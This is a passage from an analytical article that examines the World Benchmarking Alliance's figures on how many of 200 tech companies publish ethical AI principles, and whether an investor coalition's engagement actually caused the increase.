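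WBA also narrowed its definition of AI principles. According to the research guidance on Wikirate, an open platform for data on companies, a company must have written the principles itself, and annual or sustainability reports don't qualify. About ten of the 52 entries on WBA's 2023 list would have failed this test, because four companies relied on outside principles, such as the EU's ethics guidelines, and six on sections of their annual or sustainability reports. The 2026 results are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

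### The rise in published principles

The table gives WBA's results for the same benchmark of 200 companies. A dash means that WBA published no comparable figure.

| Results published | Have AI principles | Include human rights in them | Have a committee on AI ethics | Explain how they apply the principles | Assess AI's impact on human rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 44 | – | – | – | – |
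| September 2023 | 52 | 31 | 19 | 8 | 6 |
| September 2024 | 71 | 38 | 41 | 29 | 16 |
| January 2026 | 77 | 41 | – | – | 0 under stricter criteria |

The 2024 figures come from the World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024). They include the largest increase in the series, with 19 more companies publishing principles in a year. In January 2026, the Alliance reported that only nine companies had published principles for the first time in 2025 and warned that progress could stall.

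Adding those nine to the previous 71 would give 80 companies, but the total was 77, so at least three that counted in 2024 must have dropped out, probably because of the narrower definition. Five of the 71 had endorsed someone else's principles instead of writing their own.

The January results look weaker beyond the headline figure of 38%. Only 38 companies committed to an international or regional framework for AI, and 24 explained how they govern it internally. *Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance* (2026), a later World Benchmarking Alliance brief based on the same data, found that nearly 60% of the companies met none of the five elements and fewer than 13% met more than half.

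WBA's two conflicting figures for 2021 may measure different things. Perhaps 20 companies had explicitly committed to abide by AI principles, while 33 had published principles with or without such a commitment. In September 2023, WBA found a clear commitment at only 24 of the 52 companies with principles. If the 20 and the 24 measure the same thing, the number of companies doing what the investors originally asked for rose by only four, even though the benchmark had grown by 50 companies.

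### From principles to practice

The number of companies that explained how they apply their principles rose from eight to 29 in the year to September 2024, and the number with a relevant committee more than doubled. But the investors published their request for such disclosures only in February 2024, and Phase II dialogues began some months later, so the investors had little time to influence these figures.

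In its 2025 report, the World Benchmarking Alliance presents two companies as examples of good practice, and their explanations are fairly concrete. SAP, the German software company, requires an ethics assessment for every AI project and says it has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years. It prohibits some uses and turns down projects that fail its standards. Spark, a telecoms company in New Zealand, has a dashboard that alerts its teams when a machine learning model breaks the company's rules on bias.

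Most companies publish far less than this, and a committee may do little in practice. In *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI* (2026), Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues write that many investors still struggle to tell which companies manage AI risks well and which merely make promises. Counting published principles isn't enough to tell them apart.

Human rights have also lagged behind. In WBA's 2025 report, the number of companies with human rights in their principles rose from 31 to 38, but their share of the companies with principles fell from 60% to 53%. WBA wrote that this group had "shrunk slightly", although only its share had fallen. The share was still 53% in January 2026.

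Jobs receive even less attention. The World Benchmarking Alliance searched the 200 companies' material on AI for references to the workforce and found them at 26. Only Deutsche Telekom explicitly mentioned that AI may displace jobs.

In the summary of its January 2026 results, the World Benchmarking Alliance states that none of the companies disclose the results of human rights impact assessments. Yet a month earlier, in the coalition's progress report, it had praised Microsoft for publishing one. Microsoft had hired the law firm Foley Hoag after shareholders raised concerns about the technology it provided to government agencies. The published assessment sets out its scope and methods, along with detailed findings and recommendations.

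These statements are compatible only if the January claim is read more narrowly. Later in the January article, WBA writes that no company showed proof of *comprehensive* assessments of the AI systems it develops, buys or deploys. Microsoft did publish results, but only for part of its business. Its assessment covers technology licensed to law enforcement agencies, and WBA writes in the same article that it "comes close" to meeting the new criteria. WBA kept to the narrower wording in its July 2026 blog post.

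The fall from 16 companies to none therefore mostly reflects tougher criteria. But even the companies that claimed to carry out suitable assessments rarely disclosed what the assessments covered, which groups were affected or what they found. Microsoft's example suggests that shareholders can get more than a statement of principles, although WBA doesn't say that these shareholders acted through the coalition.

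### The claim of 19 out of 44

In its 2025 report, the World Benchmarking Alliance says that 19 of the 44 companies targeted in Phase I published their first AI principles during that phase. That would be a success rate of 43%. PRI gives the same figure in its account of the coalition's award.

The figure seems to come from the 2023 progress report, in which the World Benchmarking Alliance described the group as 19 of the 200 companies in the benchmark. It counted 14 companies from the 2021 benchmark and five that it assessed for the first time in 2023: Capgemini, HPE, Juniper Networks, NXP and Panasonic. But the investors had chosen their 44 targets from the 150 companies in the 2021 benchmark, which didn't include those five. By this count, at most 14 of the 44 targets, or 32%, could be among the 19.

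According to WBA's 2023 table, four of the five newcomers adopted their principles in 2021, before the coalition existed, and only Panasonic adopted its principles in 2022. WBA also wrote that coalition members had led outreach to all 19 companies, but four of the five newcomers (all except Capgemini) are missing from the 2025 list, which is supposed to include every company the investors tried to engage.

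The dates allow a rough recount:

| What is counted | Companies |
|---|---|
| Companies in WBA's claim | 19 |
| Companies with principles dated 2022 or 2023 | 17 |
| Those that are also on the 2025 list of companies approached | 11 |
| Those that are also marked as having responded to investors | 8 |

The 11 are Alibaba, Baidu, eBay, Infineon, KPN, Nokia, Palantir, SoftBank, Spark, Twilio and Verizon. eBay, SoftBank and Twilio are not marked as having responded. Cisco took part in the coalition's launch and has principles dated 2022, but it isn't on the 2025 list. If this is an omission, the count should be 12.

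Even 11 may be too high. The table gives only years, so a company could have published its principles early in 2022, months before anyone wrote to it. Some of the 11 may also have been approached for the first time in Phase II. eBay's entry refers to a code of conduct for third parties, which most people would not consider a company's own AI principles.

The count could also be too low. A company may have adopted principles internally in 2021 and published them later. Others may have published theirs between September 2023, when the table ends, and the start of Phase II. WBA could have made a fresh count for the whole of Phase I and got 19 again, but if so it hasn't published the names. On the available evidence, about a quarter of the 44 companies published their first principles during the campaign.

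### How much did the investors cause?

The best evidence for the coalition's influence is that the pace increased after it formed. Among the first 100 companies, only Adobe joined the group with ethical AI principles in 2021. Another 14 had joined by March 2023, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour*, or 15 according to the 2025 report.

However, WBA's own dates make this acceleration look doubtful. Companies adopted 14 of the 52 sets of principles in 2021, 12 in 2022 and five in the first eight months of 2023, so adoption peaked the year before the coalition formed. Part of the apparent jump probably came from principles that already existed in 2021 but that WBA hadn't found or had judged insufficient. Some may also have appeared too late for the 2021 edition, since WBA did its research and checking from June to November 2021, according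 to its *Digital Inclusion Benchmark* page.

In its 2025 report, the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) wrote that some companies had privately confirmed that pressure through the coalition "sparked or accelerated" their decision to publish. This deserves some weight because it is the only evidence about the companies' reasons. But WBA doesn't name the companies or say how many there were, and a company has good reason to tell its shareholders that their views made a difference.

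WBA hasn't published a comparison between the companies investors approached and similar companies they didn't approach, but its lists allow a crude one. By WBA's dates, 165 of the 200 companies had no AI principles at the end of 2021, and 58 of those 165 are on the coalition's 2025 list. By September 2023, 11 of the 58 (19%) had adopted principles, compared with six of the other 107 (6%). The pattern was the same in 2025, when six of the nine companies that published principles for the first time were on the coalition's list.

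This difference is considerable, but the comparison is biased in the coalition's favour. The 2025 list includes companies that investors first approached in Phase II, when they wanted to discuss how companies applied their principles and so had an obvious reason to choose companies that already had principles. Investors also tend to choose prominent companies, which face more pressure from governments, customers and the press.

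Companies that responded to the investors' letters did only slightly better than those that ignored them, a smaller gap than one would expect if dialogue with investors was what mattered. Of the 36 responsive companies that had no principles at the end of 2021, eight (22%) had adopted them by September 2023, compared with three of the 22 unresponsive ones (14%). With numbers this low, the difference could easily be chance. A letter may also have influenced a company that never answered it. Analog Devices, for example, answered neither the investors nor WBA's researchers, and it published its first principles in 2025.

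Other events gave companies strong reasons to publish principles. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the coalition's launch, and many technology companies rushed to add generative AI to their products. The European Parliament adopted its position on the EU AI Act in June 2023, and the Act became law the following year. China introduced rules for generative AI in 2023, and the US government obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies.

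Neither ChatGPT nor the investors' campaign can explain much of the increase that WBA reported in March 2023. WBA collected the data during 2022, and the campaign was only a few months old by the end of that year. ChatGPT, the campaign and the AI Act are all more plausible causes of the increase in the year to September 2024, but a yearly count can't separate their effects.

The slowdown in 2025 weakens the case that investors were the main cause of the progress. The number of companies publishing principles for the first time fell by half, even though the coalition had more members than ever and was approaching far more companies than in Phase I. This may be because the companies most willing to publish principles had probably done so already, and because the investors were now asking for other things too. WBA also pointed to the weakening of AI regulation in the United States and the EU,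 which would ease the pressure on companies. If that explanation is right, regulation was responsible for some of the earlier progress.

Differences between countries also suggest that factors other than investor pressure contributed to the progress. In its July 2026 brief, the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) reported that 64% of the Japanese companies it assessed had AI principles, compared with 18% of the Chinese ones. It wrote that adoption "appears to align with" the strength of each jurisdiction's guidance and regulation, and suggested that Japan's early national guidelines for businesses may have helped. It mentioned investor pressure only as a possible reason, along with the risk of lawsuits, for the performance of the better American companies. The link between regulation and adoption is also only a correlation, but WBA runs the coalition and so had reason to emphasise investors'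 influence.

WBA's wording about the coalition varies in a similar way. In 2023 it wrote that the dialogues had "helped push" 14 companies to announce principles, but its page about the March 2023 benchmark said only that the progress was "coinciding" with the dialogues. In the 2025 report, it described "a clear and consistent correlation" between the companies approached and those publishing principles, but later wrote that the growth in disclosure "demonstrates the coalition's effectiveness". In their statement, published by the World Benchmarking Alliance (2024), the investors wrote more modestly of "some progress".

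The investors most likely brought forward a handful of announcements, at a time when many technology companies would have published AI principles anyway. WBA is in the best position to test this. It could publish when the investors first contacted each company and when that company released its principles, which would at least show which came first.

### The two awards

The coalition won two awards in 2025. In September, PRI gave it the Recognition for Action award on human rights, which is for initiatives that advance human rights through investment. In December, it won the International Corporate Governance Network's Excellence in Stewardship Award, which recognises people and initiatives that help bring about effective stewardship in their markets.

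The World Benchmarking Alliance cites both awards as recognition of the coalition's role in improving companies' disclosures. The awards show that other investors think highly of how the coalition works, but neither involved a published test of whether companies would have acted differently without it. A guest contributor wrote PRI's case study of the winner, and PRI states that including an example doesn't mean endorsing it. The case study gives no further evidence for the claim of 19 out of 44, so it isn't independent confirmation.
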